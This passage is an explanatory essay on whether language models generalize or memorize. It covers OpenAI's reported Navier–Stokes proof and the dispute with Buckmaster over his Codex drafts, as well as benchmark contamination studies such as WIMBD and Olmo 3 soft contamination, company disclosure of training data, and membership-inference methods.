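All these studies needed the corpus, but some generalization is visible without it, because some questions had no existing answer to copy. Willison (2026) reported at the start of August that OpenAI's models had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which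 a computer checks every step.

Lean establishes that the proof is correct, and the problem's history is good evidence that the proof is new. If a complete solution had been on the public web, some mathematician would almost certainly have noticed it. Outsiders can therefore tell, without seeing the training data, that the system went beyond it. This is a counterexample to the strong reading of Elazar's claim.

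Few questions are like this, however, and a famous success doesn't show how often a model generalizes. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. A test on a set of new problems chosen in advance counts the failures too. In June 2026, Nature reported on First Proof, a project that gave four AI systems ten research-level problems that weren't in their training data and had specialists grade the answers.

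A proof can also be new as a whole while its main ideas are old. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's system relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This makes it hard to say how much the system contributed, though it doesn't make the proof a copy, since human mathematicians also build on each other's work. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet while they worked, so an idea might have come from the training data, a page they read or their own attempts.

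### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

A public dispute soon began over where the ideas came from. Elazar doesn't appear to have commented on it, but the dispute is a good case for applying his argument. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. On 15 August they obtained a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. They too used a smooth outside force, an approach that Buckmaster said almost nobody else was pursuing.

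Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he asked the company whether its model had trained on those sessions and said he got no answer about training. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and wasn't accusing anyone, but he called for an independent investigation.

OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realized the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI explains the shared approach by saying it assigned all four to different groups of agents. It also says that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no outside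 force. Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different.

OpenAI was less definite about training. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, notes that by default the company doesn't train on data from enterprise customers, while people with personal accounts can opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

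A few days later, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked about the earlier prompts. If the statement is accurate, it covers prompts from the August breakthrough on the Euler equations but not those from the groundwork before it.

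Elazar's argument holds here because outsiders can't check any of this against the training data. The problem's long history makes it very unlikely that a published solution was in the corpus, but it doesn't rule out private drafts. Open data would let researchers search for those drafts, though finding them wouldn't prove that they had helped. To learn whether the rumours influenced the people who directed the agents, investigators would also need the prompts and the agents' messages. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts.

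## Test questions in the training data and models that keep it closed

The doubt over Buckmaster's drafts also applies to ordinary test scores, because researchers put most of their tests online and developers collect training text from the web. If the training data is open, outsiders can search it for the test questions.

### Searching ten corpora

Elazar and twelve co-authors built What's In My Big Data? (WIMBD) for searches of this kind and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The toolkit covers ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. To count items such as email addresses, it splits a corpus among many processors and adds up their results. A tally of every 10-gram would not fit in memory, so the program uses a formula to assign each sequence to a slot in a smaller table, and two sequences occasionally share a slot. For searches, it uses an index that lists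 the documents containing each word.

The team looked for 82 test sets in four of the corpora. They counted a question as contaminated if a single document contained all of its inputs word for word. In the RTE test, for example, each question gives two sentences and the task is to judge whether the first implies the second, so both had to appear in the same document. The team left out tests with only one input, such as a film review to classify as positive or negative, because a review can easily be on the web even if the test is not.

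For 15 of the 82 test sets, at least one corpus contained 5% or more of the questions. The table gives the percentages for four of these test sets and for WinoGrande, which was in none of the corpora.

| Test | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 100.00 |
| RTE (implication) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 67.47 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 64.43 | 49.43 | 18.57 | 60.21 |
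| Winograd Schema Challenge | 29.30 | 30.40 | 32.23 | 58.24 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model trained on RedPajama could have seen every COPA question, while one trained on the Pile would have seen hardly any. Each of the other 67 test sets had less than 5% of its examples in any one of the four corpora. The paper states that these test sets do not appear in the corpora, but its full results show traces of many, including 4.28% of XSum, a summarization test, in RedPajama. The 15 include only 11 distinct tests, because four appear twice under different names.

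### Missing answers and reworded questions

These percentages can overstate contamination. The team didn't check whether the documents also contained the answers, because different copies of a test record them differently ("entailment" in one, 0 in another). The inputs could also appear anywhere in a document and still count as a match. The task in WiC is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Many of these sentences came from dictionaries, so a dictionary page that contained both could count as a match.

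Later work suggests that training data often contains the answers to test questions. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 46 terabytes of text for material from 24 tests. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings turned up. Twelve of the tests had more than trivial contamination, and a large majority of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer. The highest figure, 40% for the reading test SQuAD, is less alarming than it sounds, because for reading tests they searched for the passage, not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia.

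Exact matching also misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. A program converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and an AI judge then examined the closest matches.

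The judge found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the competition website Codeforces. The authors call these figures lower bounds, but with up to 500 candidates per problem, even a low rate of false matches would inflate them. No single published method for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The search also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported Olmo 3's score, word for word in the post-training data. Ai2 has since fixed this.

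To see whether reworded test questions affect scores, the team trained three models further on 10,000 examples each, of which 500 were reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. These models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. The team calls this proportion of reworded questions realistic, but took it from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises, and its search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The proportion is probably realistic only for tests that people imitate as often as beginners' exercises.

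Not all of this clearly counts as contamination. One MBPP problem is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise, and a model that learned to do it from other people's code has learned what the test is meant to measure. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The gains on MuSR didn't carry over to a related test, which Spiesberger and colleagues call "shallow generalization", but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that related test throughout, so it was a weak check. An open corpus lets researchers debate this using actual examples, but it doesn't settle how to distinguish learning a skill from learning a test.

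### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known set of 273 questions about pronouns, shows what researchers can find out with and without the corpus. Its designers proposed it as a test of common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The designers hoped that nobody could answer such questions from word statistics alone.

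By 2021, RoBERTa could answer 89.7% of Winograd schema questions correctly after training on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar questions. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether this was common sense by removing information needed to answer the questions. One version deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and another kept only "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. People can't answer such questions sensibly, and guessing gives 50%, but RoBERTa scored 60.7% on the first version and 64.9% on the second.

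Some of the questions therefore contain clues that let a model answer without understanding the sentence. In the Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya gives the example of a tree that crashes through a roof, after which the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can choose the roof on that basis alone.

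Elazar and colleagues also changed the scoring. Each question is paired with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer, and they gave credit only when the model got both right, which lowered RoBERTa's score from 89.7% to 79.4%. They then tested models that had not had the extra training on WinoGrande, using sentences in which the model had to fill in "large" or "small". On the WinoGrande questions, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on both questions in a pair.

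The team needed only the model and the test, not the training data, to show that a high score was poor evidence of common sense, which counts against the strong reading of Elazar's claim. But they suspected that RoBERTa had memorized the trophy question, which is very popular online, and they noted that the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 contained some of the test.

Two years later, the WIMBD search found between 29% and 58% of the test's questions in each of the four corpora, which only access to the data could reveal. But RoBERTa's corpus wasn't among the four, so the search doesn't explain RoBERTa's scores on the ruined questions. Those scores could reflect word associations, memorized questions or both. RoBERTa scored only about 53% on ruined WinoGrande questions, which fits either explanation, because WinoGrande was absent from the corpora and its designers had filtered out questions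 with obvious associations.

### What companies disclose

For most commercial models, outsiders can't run such a search. Elazar and his WIMBD coauthors criticized the developers of GPT-4 and of Google's PaLM 2 for revealing little about the sources, size and contents of their training data. Erik Arakelyan, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told Ananya that without the data there is "no way to prove or disprove" contamination.

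*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what 30 developers had published about their main models by September 2024. Nine had given enough information for outsiders to judge whether test questions were in the training data. Four of these had open data, and five, including OpenAI and Meta, had published their own statistics. This was a low standard, since the researchers didn't assess the quality of the developers' methods.

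*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The criteria and the companies changed between the two years. They also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the results don't show that the number of developers disclosing overlap fell from nine to none. Releasing model weights doesn't guarantee disclosure either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release theirs but averaged only 30.

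### Substitutes for access

A developer can search its own training data for test questions and publish the result. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and reported no contamination on Codeforces problems. Someone on Twitter then found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones. Memorization is the most likely explanation, although ten problems is a small sample and the recent ones may have been harder. OpenAI had looked for matching strings of 50 characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried that method on their duplicates of Codeforces problems, it caught 6.5% of them. A developer's report of contamination is therefore good evidence, but a report of no contamination is only as reliable as the search behind it, which outsiders can't repeat.

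Membership inference tries to detect whether a model was trained on a given text without the developer's help. Most methods rely on models giving higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Many of the promising early results came from comparing old Wikipedia articles with new ones, which a simple program can tell apart by their vocabulary without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, removed this flaw by taking a model saved partway through training and comparing text it had just seen with text that came later in the same shuffled corpus. They measured how often a method ranks a training text above an unseen one, where guessing would score 0.5. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

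Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, got better results by training many reference models for comparison, but the score stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Their largest model had one billion parameters, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the procedure for a commercial model. Researchers also need open data to test any of these methods, because they have to know which texts were in the training data.

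A whole test is easier to detect than a single document. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the most statistically careful method uses the order of the questions. If the test file wasn't in the training data, the model should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. A clear preference for the published order is strong evidence that the file was in the training data. The method can't detect reworded questions or questions that appeared separately in the training data, and it requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, also work with sets of texts, and can limit the share of false identifications. Their method requires texts that were certainly not in the training data. For a closed model, the natural choice is recent text, which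 could bring back the problem of comparing old writing with new.

Some probes require only chat access to the model. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, whose first author also worked on WIMBD, describes one that hides the most surprising words in a passage and has the model fill them in. A model that restores a word nobody could guess from context has very probably memorized the passage. The researchers identified many such passages for models like GPT-4. A failure is only weak evidence that the passage wasn't in the training data, because models don't memorize most of their training data, and a developer can train a model not to reveal what it has memorized. The method also can't show which copy of the text the model learned from.

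The remaining option is to use questions that the model can't have seen. Private tests keep the questions off the web, but everyone else has to trust whoever holds them, and running the test on a company's servers gives the company the questions. Tests written after a model's training data ends avoid these problems until the next model comes out. Success on new questions, such as the recent proofs of open mathematical problems, is evidence of generalization. It doesn't show how far the model generalized, because the training data may contain very similar questions, as it did for three quarters of the Codeforces problems.

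Arakelyan's statement is therefore too strong in one respect, because outsiders can sometimes prove that a closed model was trained on test questions. They can do this by showing that the model favors the published order of the questions or can restore a word removed from one. But they can't prove that a model wasn't trained on a test, so they have to trust a company that says so.

### The costs of openness

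Open data would make these checks easier, but the corpora contain contact details that people may not want republished. The WIMBD team estimated that mC4-en, the largest of its text corpora, contains about 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. They searched for strings in the right format, checked 100 matches of each kind by hand and scaled down the totals by the share that were genuine. Only 66 of the 100 phone numbers were genuine, so the phone number estimate is rough, and many of the entries belong to organizations. RedPajama has about 35 million email addresses and 70 million phone numbers. Models can reproduce personal details even from a closed corpus, but a public search index makes those details much easier to look up.

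Copyright gives companies a more direct reason for secrecy. The longest document in both the Pile and RedPajama is a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social sciences. Anyone, including its publisher, can find it there. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Openly licensed collections such as the Common Pile leave out most modern books.

Publishing training data can also harm a developer's reputation. Spiesberger and colleagues could find contaminated tests in Olmo 3 only because Ai2 had published the data. They warn readers not to assume that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because that would be unfair and would give developers a "perverse incentive against transparency".

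Finally, the corpora are enormous. Elazar and his co-authors concede that even if OpenAI or Google released their data, "it's unclear where to start understanding it in its entirety". Searching helps only with questions that someone thinks to ask, but searching for exact wording now takes far fewer resources than it did. Xu and colleagues indexed their 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and the index takes up less than half as much space as the text. Searching by meaning still takes a lot of computation, which is why the Olmo 3 study covered only 1% of the pretraining data.

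On 10 July 2025, Elazar (2025) shared an essay on Bluesky about what fully open machine learning requires, and commented that universities and open-source developers should be open about their data despite these problems. He wrote that researchers should study and document the problems but not give up on open data because of them. He was addressing people who already publish their data or might be willing to. A different argument would be needed for a company that fears lawsuits, or for a report like the one on Olmo 3.
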